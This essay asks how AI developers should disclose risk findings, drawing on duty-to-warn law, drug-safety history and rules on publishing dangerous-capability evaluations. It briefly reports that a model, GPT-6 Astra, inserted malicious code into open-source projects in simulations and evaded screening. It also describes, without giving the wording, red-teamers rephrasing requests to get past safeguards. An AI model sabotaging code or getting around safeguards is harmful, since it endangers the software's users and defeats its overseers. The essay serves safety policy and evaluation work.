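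A developer is often in the doctor's position. AISI found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra sometimes slipped malicious code into open-source projects. Nobody can list the volunteers whose projects it might attack in reality, but OpenAI can tell the businesses that run Astra, many of which are its own customers, to limit the model's internet access and check what it does online. If a developer can't reach the businesses either, because it published the model's weights, it would have to warn them publicly.

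### When the law requires a warning to everyone

In product-liability cases, American courts generally expect a manufacturer to give its users, as a class, reasonable warnings of foreseeable dangers they wouldn't know about. The maker of a power saw prints the same warning on every box without knowing which customer will be careless, and an injured customer doesn't have to show that the company had her in mind.

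This is the better model for harm to a developer's own users. The company supplies much the same product to millions of people, knows more about its faults than they do and can put a notice where they will see it. The duty in *Tarasoff* instead fits a case where the company's monitoring finds a user threatening a particular person. A developer could easily have both duties at once.

The product model is weaker for dangers discovered after the sale, because the duty to warn is then narrower and depends partly on identification. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product-liability law, a summary that many courts consult, the duty depends on whether the seller can identify the people it would warn, whether they are probably unaware of the risk, whether they can act on a warning, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the burden. The seller has to identify the people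 who would receive the warning, who need not be the eventual victims. A chatbot company with an address for every account can do this easily, while the developer of an open-weight model often can't. But that difficulty is a better excuse for not contacting users individually than for not posting a notice on a website.

Warnings to users also assume that users want to avoid the harm. Someone who wants to make a pathogen would welcome the information that a model can help, and the people he means to hurt may never have used the model. The rule in *Thompson* doesn't cover those people because nobody can identify them, and a product warning would reach the attacker rather than them. For misuse, a duty to publish has to rest on what defenders, regulators and voters can do with the result. That basis is closer to the purpose of the state laws on catastrophic risk.

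A warning doesn't excuse a company from repairing its product. If OpenAI can reasonably train a model not to encourage delusions, mentioning the problem in a model report doesn't fulfill its responsibility. Lawyers dispute whether a model, or the text it writes, counts as a product.

### How much difference a named victim makes

Researchers later studied Schelling's guess about the six-year-old girl under the name "identifiable victim effect". If officials and executives are subject to it, they may neglect statistical risks for reasons unrelated to the arguments above. However, the evidence for the effect has become much weaker over time.

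In a series of field experiments, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that when people were taught that donors favour identifiable victims, they gave less to those victims and no more to statistical ones. But in 2024 Maier and colleagues repeated part of this work and found no identifiable victim effect. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, records the attempt as failed. The effect explained an estimated 0.000 of the variation in giving (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.003).

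In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 earlier results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.10. A correlation of that size accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The average was 0.10 for appeals that identified a single victim and slightly negative for those that identified a group. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed these studies, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average fell to 0.002.

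Other experiments suggest that a named victim affects feelings more reliably than behaviour. Moche and colleagues (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, found that identifying a child increased people's emotional response but mostly not their willingness to donate, and in one experiment people were willing to give less. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference in donations, volunteering or policy support between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, where people allocated vaccines, identifying a single person had no effect or a negative one in two of three experiments.

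*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the study that bears most directly on AI, led by Tabi Ward. Her team gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots, chemical weapons or another AI risk. Some read about one victim and others read statistics about the scale of the problem. Both kinds of story raised concern, but the statistical stories raised it slightly less (b = −0.06, p = 0.016).

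Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and this accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. (One figure caption reverses the vividness result, but the text and statistics agree.) After the researchers adjusted for vividness and how controllable the risk seemed, the remaining effect of the type of victim was small and not significant. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't vary vividness separately from the type of victim, and readers who were already more worried by a story might have rated it as more vivid.

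The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only one that hadn't come from a news report. A hypothetical victim can therefore hold readers' attention about as well as a real one. A developer that knows only a rate could print a realistic case beside it, clearly labelled as invented, and lose little by having nobody to name. Ward's team took no position on whether more concern is a good thing.

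These experiments involved members of the public, mostly deciding whether to donate or how worried to be. Officials and companies decide in groups, with lawyers and budgets, and may behave differently. The nearest evidence comes from health care. In *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments*, people with a stake in a publicly funded health system discussed whether patients should get costly new drugs before a decision on funding. They talked readily about probabilities and numbers, but became more inclined to make an exception after reading about individual, fictitious patients. The shift was clearest after a patient representative described his own experience. But the researchers recorded what people said in a discussion and had no comparison group, so this doesn't show that a real funding decision would have changed.

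None of these studies examined how developers decide whether to publish test results. If companies do disclose risks to identifiable people sooner, the reason could be fear of lawsuits rather than sympathy, because a victim who knows what happened can sue.

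## What happened when medicine published risks of this kind?

Drug regulators have published statistical risks for decades, which has left some record of how people respond to them. In 1995, British officials estimated that each year about 30 in every 100,000 women on certain newer contraceptive pills developed a blood clot in a vein, compared with about 15 in 100,000 on an older kind. If that was right, about half the women who had a clot on the newer pills would have had one on the older pill too. Even after a clot had formed, no test could show whether that particular woman would have had one on the older pill.

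A developer would be in the same position if more users became delusional with one version of its chatbot than with another.

### Publishing a suspicion before confirming it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a quarterly list of medicines that may carry a newly noticed serious risk. It finds these medicines partly by searching a database of reports about patients who came to harm after taking a drug. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that Congress required the list in section 921 of a 2007 law. In 2016, Congress also told the agency to publish its criteria for posting.

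Those criteria are in a staff manual, FDA (2011), which the agency revised in December 2025. A suspected risk goes on the list if the database contributed to the suspicion, the risk is new or potentially serious, and staff have decided it deserves a full evaluation. They don't wait for the evaluation to finish, and the criteria don't require them to identify the patients at risk.

The agency publishes the list about 90 days after the quarter ends, so a suspected risk that qualified for the list on 1 January could stay unpublished for almost six months. It gives makers of brand-name drugs at least 72 hours' notice. It may hold an entry back if it is about to take enforcement action over the same problem.

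FDA's *January - March 2026* list has 20 entries, including one for seizures with Qelbree, a drug for attention deficit disorder. Each entry gives the product, the suspected risk and the status of the evaluation. By 4 June, the agency had decided that two of the 20 needed no action and was still evaluating the rest. No entry includes a rate or a number of cases, so a reader can't tell whether a reaction affects one patient in 100 or one in a million.

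The FDA states alongside the list that a listing doesn't mean it has concluded that the drug causes the harm. It adds that it isn't suggesting patients stop taking the drug, and that patients with questions should ask whoever treats them. This disclaimer matters when a drug has millions of users. FDA's *April - June 2025* list, for example, includes intestinal obstruction as a possible risk of the class of drugs that includes Ozempic and Wegovy, and the agency was still evaluating this in March 2026. The FDA has closed other entries from the same quarter. It added a warning about liver injury to the labels of two multiple sclerosis drugs, but took no action over a reported device fault in a generic osteoporosis injection.

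Most of these suspicions lead to regulatory action. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a BMJ study, followed the 603 that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them by December 2021, and 322 of those (78%) led to action, nearly always a label change. Even if none of the unresolved cases had led to action, the share would still have been 53%. That is a high rate for a list of suspicions, although staff had dropped the weakest candidates before posting.

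Regulatory action doesn't prove that a drug caused the harm. The researchers looked for published studies on a subset of the suspicions and found relevant ones for 57 that the FDA had resolved. At least one study supported the agency's decision in only 17 of those cases. Either the FDA had unpublished evidence or it acted on weak evidence. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out that no accepted standard exists for telling a true signal from a false one, and that about two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on individual case reports.

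The BMJ study also counted only the agency's actions and has no data on what patients did, so it can't show whether a dry table with a disclaimer avoids scaring people away from useful drugs, or whether hardly anyone reads it.

### The 1995 pill warning

Many people heard about Britain's 1995 warning on contraceptive pills. In July that year, the World Health Organization gave the UK's Medicines Control Agency early evidence that pills containing desogestrel or gestodene, known as third-generation pills, raised the risk of blood clots. The agency asked two other research teams for data, which arrived in early October. On 13 October, the government's independent advisers, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, called for an urgent warning before the researchers had published their findings.

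Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, described what followed to Parliament (Hansard, 1995). On 18 October his department posted letters to 190,000 doctors and pharmacists. The agency planned to tell the public the next afternoon, so that doctors could read their letters first. But journalists started calling at about 9 a.m., so the agency moved the announcement to noon. Harriet Harman, for the opposition, complained that more than a million women had been told to seek advice from doctors who were "themselves in the dark". She said some doctors still had no letter by the end of Friday.

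The advice that women should keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor was sensible, because the risk of a clot was only about half the risk in pregnancy. But few people could judge the size of the danger from the official statements. Calman (1995), then Chief Medical Officer, defended the decision in *Anatomy of a Pill scare*. He wrote that the pills carried "twice the risk" of other pills and that the risk was small, but gave no rate. Dorrell gave none in his statement to Parliament either.

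The rates in the middle two rows below come from a ministerial answer in Hansard (1996), and the other two come from a European assessment, EMA (2001).

| Group | Clots per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Women not taking a combined pill | 5 to 10 a year |
| Women on the older pill | about 15 a year |
| Women on the pills in the warning | about 30 a year |
| Pregnancies | 60 |

The doubling therefore meant one extra clot a year for about every 6,700 women, which people often round to one in 7,000.

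Abortions in England and Wales then rose for the first time in five years. There were 177,225 in 1996, up by over 13,500, or 8.3%, from 1995, according to The Independent's *Abortions rise by 8 per cent after contraceptive pill scare*. The Independent's *Health* put the increase in the teenage rate at nearly 16%. The timing also fits the pill scare, since the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 the following June.

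These national totals can't show how many of the abortions the warning caused. Estimates of how many women stopped taking the pill also vary widely. According to The Independent, a study from the national statistics office suggested that one pill user in 20 may have stopped because of the warning, while BPAS, a charity that provides abortions, said that 41% of women had stopped immediately. If BPAS surveyed its own clients, it would have found a high figure, because women who stopped were more likely to become pregnant and need its help. Even one in 20 would be a great many women, though, and the warning seems likely to have caused a good part of the rise.

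The warning probably didn't cause more clots than it prevented, even though pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pill. About 1.5 million women were taking the seven brands. If all of them had switched to the older pill, they would have avoided about 225 clots a year on the official figures, whereas even 30,000 unplanned pregnancies would have caused only about 18. The main harm was the unwanted pregnancies themselves.

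But the benefit may have been smaller than 225. After the warning, the newer pills' share of use fell from 53% to 14% in one large set of British general practice records. If the older pill halved the risk, that switch should have cut the clot rate among all pill users by about a quarter, but the adjusted rate barely changed, going from 34.5 to 35.9 per 100,000 women a year. Another analysis of general practice records found about twice the risk on the newer pills, both before and after the warning. Long after the scare ended, doctors were still arguing over whether the doubling was real.

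Regulators who saw the evidence also gave different advice. A regulator can tell people about a doubled risk without telling them to change anything, and in April 1996 a European committee recommended that women not change their use of the pills, according to The Pharma Letter's *CPMP reaffirms third generation pill safety*. Ann Furedi called the warning a "needless panic" in a report that The Independent covered, and said that only Britain, Germany and later Norway had advised women to switch.

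British doctors had little information with which to judge the warning themselves. Guillebaud (1995) explained in the BMJ, in *Advising women on which pill to take*, that the warning rested on three unpublished studies and that etiquette prevented experts who had seen drafts from discussing them in detail. The government had asked women to see their doctors, who might have known no more than they did.

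### Antidepressants and a dispute that lasted years

In 2004, the FDA had stronger evidence for a warning about antidepressants. It pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those taking a drug showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with about 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. That October, the FDA ordered manufacturers to print a boxed warning, its most prominent type of warning, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

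Doctors could still prescribe the drugs after the warning, but they were advised to weigh the risk against the need for treatment and to watch new patients closely. Prescriptions fell anyway, and researchers have disagreed ever since about whether young people suffered as a result.

Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in the American Journal of Psychiatry in 2007 that prescriptions for young people in the United States fell by about 22% and that youth suicides rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that most of the American drop in prescriptions came after the rise in suicides. The FDA had issued earlier advisories, but it did not introduce the boxed warning until late 2004.

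Christine Lu and colleagues tried again in the BMJ in 2014, using health insurance records. Compared with the earlier trend, antidepressant use among adolescents fell by about 31% and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%, while the number of suicides didn't change. This study had better data on individual patients, but critics objected to using poisonings as a measure of suicide attempts. Some poisonings are accidents, many attempts involve other methods, and national surveys of teenagers showed no matching rise in attempts.

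The fall in treatment is well supported, but the rise in suicidal behaviour is not, because the warning reached the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of unwarned patients to compare against. Some depressed teenagers probably went without a drug that would have helped them and others avoided one that would have made them worse, but no one can identify who was in either group.

### A warning that the FDA withdrew

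Varenicline, sold as Chantix in the United States, helps people stop smoking. After reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour among its users, the FDA gave it a boxed warning in July 2009. The reports were hard to interpret because giving up nicotine can itself disturb mood. The FDA therefore required the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion, another drug with the same warning, to run a trial.

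The trial enrolled about 8,000 smokers, half of them with a history of psychiatric illness, and randomly assigned them to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Robert Anthenelli and colleagues published the results in The Lancet in 2016. Among smokers with no psychiatric history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had a serious psychiatric reaction, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among those with a psychiatric history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varenicline also helped more people quit than the other treatments. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

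A false alarm about a medicine can therefore be corrected, but in this case it took more than seven years. Some smokers presumably avoided the most effective drug during that time and went on smoking. Their number is unknown, as is the number of patients with psychiatric illness whose doctors watched them more carefully because of the warning.

### What delay cost in the Vioxx case

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in 2000, found heart attacks in 0.4% of those who took Vioxx and 0.1% of those who took an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, which the trial couldn't rule out because it had no placebo group. But the New England Journal of Medicine disclosed in 2005 that the published article had left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients.

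Doctors could read about the heart attacks in 2000, and Merck added cardiovascular information to the Vioxx label in 2002. But patients lacked a plain warning and the evidence that would have settled the argument about naproxen. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials and concluded that the company could have seen a raised risk by June 2001.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial in which patients on the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate applies risks from a few studies to the whole country, so it could be well off. But if Americans used the drug at a steady rate,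 about 60% of those cases, or more than 50,000 even at the low end of the estimate, came after June 2001.

### What a useful warning needs

Three of these four cases involved roughly the same relative risk.

| Drug | Rate with the drug | Rate in the comparison group | Relative risk | One extra case for every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer contraceptive pills | 30 per 100,000 a year | 15 per 100,000 a year | 2.0 | 6,700 women a year |
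| Antidepressants in the young | 4% in short trials | 2% in short trials | 2.0 | 50 patients |
| Vioxx | 1.50 per 100 a year | 0.78 per 100 a year | 1.9 | 140 patients a year |

If *p*₁ is the rate with the drug and *p*₀ the rate without it, the relative risk is *p*₁ / *p*₀ and the absolute increase is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Dividing one by the absolute increase gives the last column. "Twice the risk" is an accurate summary of all three rows, but it hides the fact that the extra risk for a teenager on antidepressants was more than 100 times the yearly extra risk for a woman on the pill. (The outcomes differ in severity as well, so the last column doesn't rank the drugs by how bad they are.)

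Reporting only the relative change can also make a benefit look large. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* gives the example of breast screening, where a 25% lower risk of dying from breast cancer means one fewer death among 1,000 women. It finds that patients, doctors, journalists and politicians all misread such figures. When OpenAI compared its coding agents, it published the counts, so readers can work out that GPT-6 Astra's 53% fewer severe flags meant about seven fewer per 10,000 tasks.

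It is easy to print absolute risks alongside relative ones. New Zealand's drug regulator, Medsafe (1998), put clot rates per 100,000 women in the same short table as the risk ratios. It is unclear whether printing both would have prevented the British scare, because no study at the time compared the two ways of presenting the pill result to the public. But a woman who knew that her extra risk was one in 6,700 would have had less reason to stop taking the pill immediately.

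Advice has to be easy to follow as well as correct. British women were told to keep taking the pill and see a doctor, but surgeries weren't ready for them. Doctors were told to watch young patients on antidepressants closely, but many prescribed less instead. A chatbot company that published a risk of worsening delusions would face a similar problem if it advised worried users to seek help without first notifying crisis lines. The FDA gives manufacturers 72 hours' notice, and it could be given to the people who will have to answer questions too. The pill case suggests that this head start may last only a few hours once 190,000 people have the letter.

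A plan to measure what happens after publication is also valuable. The varenicline trial settled a question that more case reports could have left open indefinitely. Nobody had such a plan for the antidepressant warning, so researchers were left to argue over its effects using insurance records. AI developers could do better at little expense. A company that already measures how often its users discuss suicide or show signs of delusion could compare those rates in the weeks before and after an announcement. It could even show randomly chosen users different wordings of a notice.

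Finally, publishers need a way to withdraw a warning. The FDA closes entries on its list, sometimes by stating that it found no need for action, and it removed the boxed warning from varenicline's label. In Britain, a minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to withdraw or amend its advice on the pill (Hansard, 1996). That was defensible if the government still believed the evidence, but it left women with conflicting advice from British and European authorities. An AI developer that publishes an early result could state what evidence would lead it to revise the result, then post any revision in the same place.

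Four famous cases can't show which of these features matters most, and people remember them partly because they went badly. The hundreds of little-noticed entries on the FDA's list are probably more typical of what happens when a regulator publishes a risk.

### Where AI differs from a drug

Most people who take a risky medicine have a doctor or pharmacist who knows their history and can suggest an alternative, but most chatbot users have nobody in that role. A developer may therefore have to put all the guidance users need in its public notice, including who is most at risk and what to do instead.

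A drug also has a known dose, and a woman takes the same pill in March as she did in January. Two people who use the same chatbot may have completely different conversations, and the company may change the model while they are using it. Long trials are therefore much less useful for chatbots. By the time a seven-year investigation had found that a chatbot did not cause delusions, its developer would have replaced it many times. AI developers need quicker and cruder checks, which will produce more false alarms.

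The FDA can demand trial data and order a company to run a new study, while California's AI law prescribes no particular test and entitles the public only to a summary. The Vioxx case shows that even a regulator with these powers can be slow to act on a company's data, so there is little reason to expect a faster response when outsiders see less data.

These differences mostly favour publishing AI results with more explanation rather than keeping them secret. Misuse results need separate consideration, because an uplift result might help an attacker in a way that a warning about blood clots can't.

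## How much detail can be published without helping misuse?

A developer can usually publish how well its model did on a biology test without giving an attacker much help. Publishing the prompts and methods behind the score is riskier, because someone could reuse them. Industry bodies, governments and researchers have proposed rules for what to publish and what to withhold, and they agree about most items. But some of the rules let a developer publish less when a model is found to be dangerous, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to check the developer's work.

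### What an attacker can learn from a test result

An information hazard is the risk that true information, once published, helps someone cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2011 paper. One type, the attention hazard, is the risk that publication draws malicious people to a possibility they had overlooked, even if the facts were already public. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison later obtained in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, a future leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his allies had learned of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make.

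The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. Publishing a headline rate mostly affects how many try, while publishing a method or prompt can also make each attempt more likely to work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people a year attempt some attack and each has a 1% chance of success. On average, 0.2 attacks a year succeed. If a published rate leads two more people to try, the average rises to 0.22. If a published method doubles everyone's chance of success, the average rises to 0.4, which a published rate could match only by leading 20 more people to try.

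Most findings about harm to a product's own users can be published in detail with little risk of helping misuse. An attacker gains nothing from learning that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A prompt that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm is riskier to publish, because a reader in a crisis might try it.

Many of the details that outside experts need are useless to attackers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a virology test with one correct choice per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required finding every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but readers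 couldn't tell that the easier format might be hiding an improvement.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, they found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.) The experts' scores would be of no use to a terrorist, but without them readers couldn't tell how capable the model was.

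### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The most detailed rules for biology come from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reflects early thinking among member companies, after discussions with experts. The document's default is to share information with a wider audience only when there is "high confidence" that doing so won't create a hazard.

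The public tier covers the research question, the general field, the type of test, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. It also includes the expertise of any human participants and their scores. Evaluators should publish one example question from a benchmark, with any hazardous part, such as the name of a virus, removed. If the benchmark is already public, they should report its methods and results in full.

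The middle tier is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and important suppliers. It includes full threat models, which describe who might attack, by what route and with what help from AI. If the potential attack is severe enough, even trusted outsiders should see little of the threat model. This tier also includes detailed interpretations of results and the detailed methods of uplift studies, though the Forum says evaluators may keep those methods entirely private.

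Experts disagreed over which disclosure tier should include the techniques evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model. Many wanted these techniques to be public, because a low score means little if the testers didn't try hard to raise it. The Frontier Model Forum found too little consensus and left them in the middle tier, but suggested that a public report might state the hours spent or the general approach.

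Specific vulnerabilities go in the private tier, which may be limited to the developer, the evaluator and national security officials. They can share the details with others after fixing the flaw or after a set period, such as 12 months. The tier also covers private test questions and the training data that improved a model's biology score. The Forum's reasons for keeping training data private include commercial secrecy as well as misuse. Commercial secrecy may be a fair concern, but it isn't about safety, and a company that combines the two reasons makes it hard for readers to judge either.

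OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra's success at evading screening fits this scheme, since the company published the score but not the plan. But Forum members have not always published what the Forum recommends. Reed and colleagues found no example question in the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, though all three developers belong to the Forum. Anthropic's report, for example, described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge without showing whether they tested memory or planning.

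### When even the headline is hazardous

The Forum marks eight of its 18 items, including the main findings, as dependent on the result, and footnotes add exceptions for others. A finding that confirms a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish even in summary, because an attacker would learn that an approach works and avoid spending months on one that might fail. An evaluator may also need to hide the branch of biology involved if naming it would show people where to look.

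Naming the model can also be hazardous, because people who want dangerous answers learn which model gives them and seldom refuses. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but its advice is inconsistent when such a model is already publicly available. In one place it recommends naming any publicly available model so that outside security experts can help. In another it says evaluators should not reveal which model they tested if it has a flaw that could significantly increase biological risk.

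How much to publish, and when, probably depends on who can fix the flaw. If the developer can repair it on its own servers, evaluators can tell the developer privately and name the model afterwards. If thousands of people run their own copies, the developer can't protect them all, and a public warning that leaves out the method may do more good than harm.

### Rules that start from openness

Canada's guidance starts from the opposite default, that evaluators should aim for maximum transparency and decide deliberately what to leave out. It recommends publishing the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest. ISED, the ministry that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, published the guidance as part of a series of posts by an international network of government testing bodies.

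ISED lists three kinds of information to withhold: dangerous test questions, findings about how to get around safeguards, and questions that future models might memorise. Withholding the third kind protects the test rather than the public, because if developers train a model on the answers, its score no longer shows how it would do on new questions. The guidance suggests holding back a large share of the questions and publishing a description of how they were written and checked, perhaps with some invented examples. The advice is voluntary and applies to every kind of evaluator.

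STREAM is closer to a checklist. McCaslin and colleagues work at METR, SecureBio, the research group GovAI and Stanford, among other places, and they consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

- why the test is relevant to a threat
- how its authors built and graded it
- how testers drew out the model's abilities
- how the model performed
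- how humans or other models performed
- how the developer interpreted the results

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The first version of the criteria covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so a developer can't use it alone for an uplift trial. It also grades the reporting rather than the test, so a bad test can earn full marks if the report describes it honestly.

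The scoring also allows for the third-party attestation that McCaslin and colleagues recommend. A developer loses no points for omitting a sensitive detail if an independent body vouches for it in the model report. For instance, if a developer can't describe how it tried to bypass its own safeguards, an AI security institute could confirm that the attempt was thorough.

The three spring 2025 reports came out before STREAM existed, so they show only how far companies were from it at the time. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues assessed, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and seven were not even partly satisfied by any. Each company also left out the kind of information that another had already published, so these omissions look more like habit than caution. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human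 scores but no confidence intervals.

### Results with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argue that a single score can mislead because a model may be capable of something dangerous and still refuse to do it. They want companies to test both what each model could do without safeguards and what it will do with them.

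Release decisions depend on both a model's dangerous abilities and its refusals. If a model is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses with them, a company may be able to sell access to it but shouldn't publish the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards. If a model lacks the dangerous ability but agrees to help anyway, releasing it may be safe for now, but the company needs better refusals before it builds a more capable model with the same method.

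Bowen and colleagues tested four models. On about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%. The researchers then gave the same models 39 requests that were more openly dangerous. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, while o1 complied with between 10% and 15%. The chemistry score alone would have made the two look equally risky. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the chemistry scores are only a proxy for what such versions could do.

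When the paper came out in March 2025, OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported only on a version that seldom refused, and Google only on the version with safeguards. DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation with its V3 model. The Forum's brief also calls for reporting risk levels before and after safeguards.

Publishing both results adds a risk because an attacker could use them together to find a model with dangerous abilities and weak refusals, the best choice for misuse. Bowen and colleagues accept that security may rule out full publication. At a minimum, they want companies to announce whether a model crossed a threshold. Companies would give the details to government institutes, which would write a public summary.

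### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments obtained voluntary safety commitments from 16 AI companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details they can't publish with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

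Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* points out that this exception limits the promise, but how much depends on what "disproportionate" modifies. If it applies only to commercial information, a company may stay silent whenever publishing would increase risk at all. If it also applies to risk, the company must weigh the added risk against the benefit of publishing. The second reading is more sensible, since almost any fact about a dangerous model could slightly help someone misuse it. On either reading, the company itself decides whether the exception applies.

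The test also works better when applied to each detail separately than to a whole report. Publishing an expert's average score might have a clear benefit and almost no risk, while publishing a working prompt from the same report might have a clear risk and almost no benefit. A company that weighed the report as a whole could use the prompt as a reason to withhold the score. The commitments also leave the timing open, because companies need only assess risk before and during training "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses this gap.

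Companies have only partly kept their promise to each publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 20 signatories by that December and 12 companies with published frameworks. Of the original 16 signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not on METR's list. A framework explains what a company intends to do, so publishing one doesn't guarantee that the company will publish test results.

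These rules, from the Forum's tiers to the Seoul commitments, all depend on what a reader could do with the information, not on whether anyone can identify the potential victims.

### One result under three sets of rules

In this invented example, a company tests an unreleased model on 200 private questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Without safeguards, the model answers 136 correctly (68%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 74%). Human experts average 55%, and the company has said that beating them would cross its capability threshold. With safeguards on, the model answers eight correctly (4%), but testers find a way of wording requests that raises this to 104 (52%).

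| Part of the result | Frontier Model Forum | ISED | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 68% score | Normally public, but perhaps only a risk level once the model crosses the threshold | Public, with the confidence interval | Public, with the confidence interval and number of runs |
| The experts' 55% | Public | No specific rule, but the default favours publishing | Public, with the experts' number, qualifications and test conditions |
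| One example question | Public, with hazardous parts removed | Public if safe, or an invented example | Public, with an answer and redactions |
| All 200 questions | Private | Withheld, with a public account of how their authors wrote and checked them | Not required; the number, format and grading are public |
| The threat model | Only a general outline is public | Purpose and context of use are public | Type of attacker, route and worrying ability are public |
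| How testers got the best performance | Trusted networks, with perhaps a general public summary | Settings and prompts are public unless they would help misuse | Public in detail, or attested by a third party |
| The wording that gets past safeguards | Private, at least until fixed | Developer and trusted institutions only | May be omitted if a third party has it |
| What result would have changed the conclusion | No specific rule | No specific rule | Public, with a note on whether the company registered it in advance |

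All three would keep the dangerous wording out of the public report. They disagree most clearly about publishing the 68%. If the company announces only that the model is high risk, an attacker learns nearly as much as they would from the number. Other readers lose more, because they can't see that the whole confidence interval lies above the experts' average. Withholding the number therefore seems to add very little safety.

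The 4% figure is accurate, but publishing it alone would be badly misleading because a change of wording raises it to 52%. The company hasn't released the model, so it can repair the flaw, test again and publish the new figure. If it can't repair the flaw, it shouldn't advertise the 4%.

### Less detail when the danger is greater

The Forum's brief says some experts argue that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and if it is right, those details can't help an attacker much. When a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish little more than the risk level.

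It is reasonable to publish more detail about a harmless model than about a dangerous one. A company that calls its own model dangerous is also easier to believe than one that calls it safe, because the admission may cost it sales. But under this approach, the public could get 20 pages about a harmless model and only one sentence about a dangerous one.

Once a company has admitted that a model is dangerous, people mostly need to know whether the safeguards work. The company could publish less about the model's abilities and more about the safeguards, including how long testers spent trying to break them and how often they succeeded, without revealing how. Bowen and colleagues' second test would supply some of these figures.

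Publishing a shorter report can also reveal that a model is probably dangerous. Suppose that one model in five crosses a danger threshold, and the company always publishes a short report when that happens. Suppose it also publishes short reports for one in ten of the safer models, perhaps because staff were busy. Anyone who sees a short report should then raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 71%. The company has revealed most of the finding but withheld the evidence for it. If it announces the crossing openly, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber rating, readers don't have to guess, but they still don't have the evidence.

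### Why readers don't always treat silence as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument for why companies shouldn't be able to hide bad results for long. Suppose five companies have models with risk scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where higher is worse. Each can publish its true score or say nothing.

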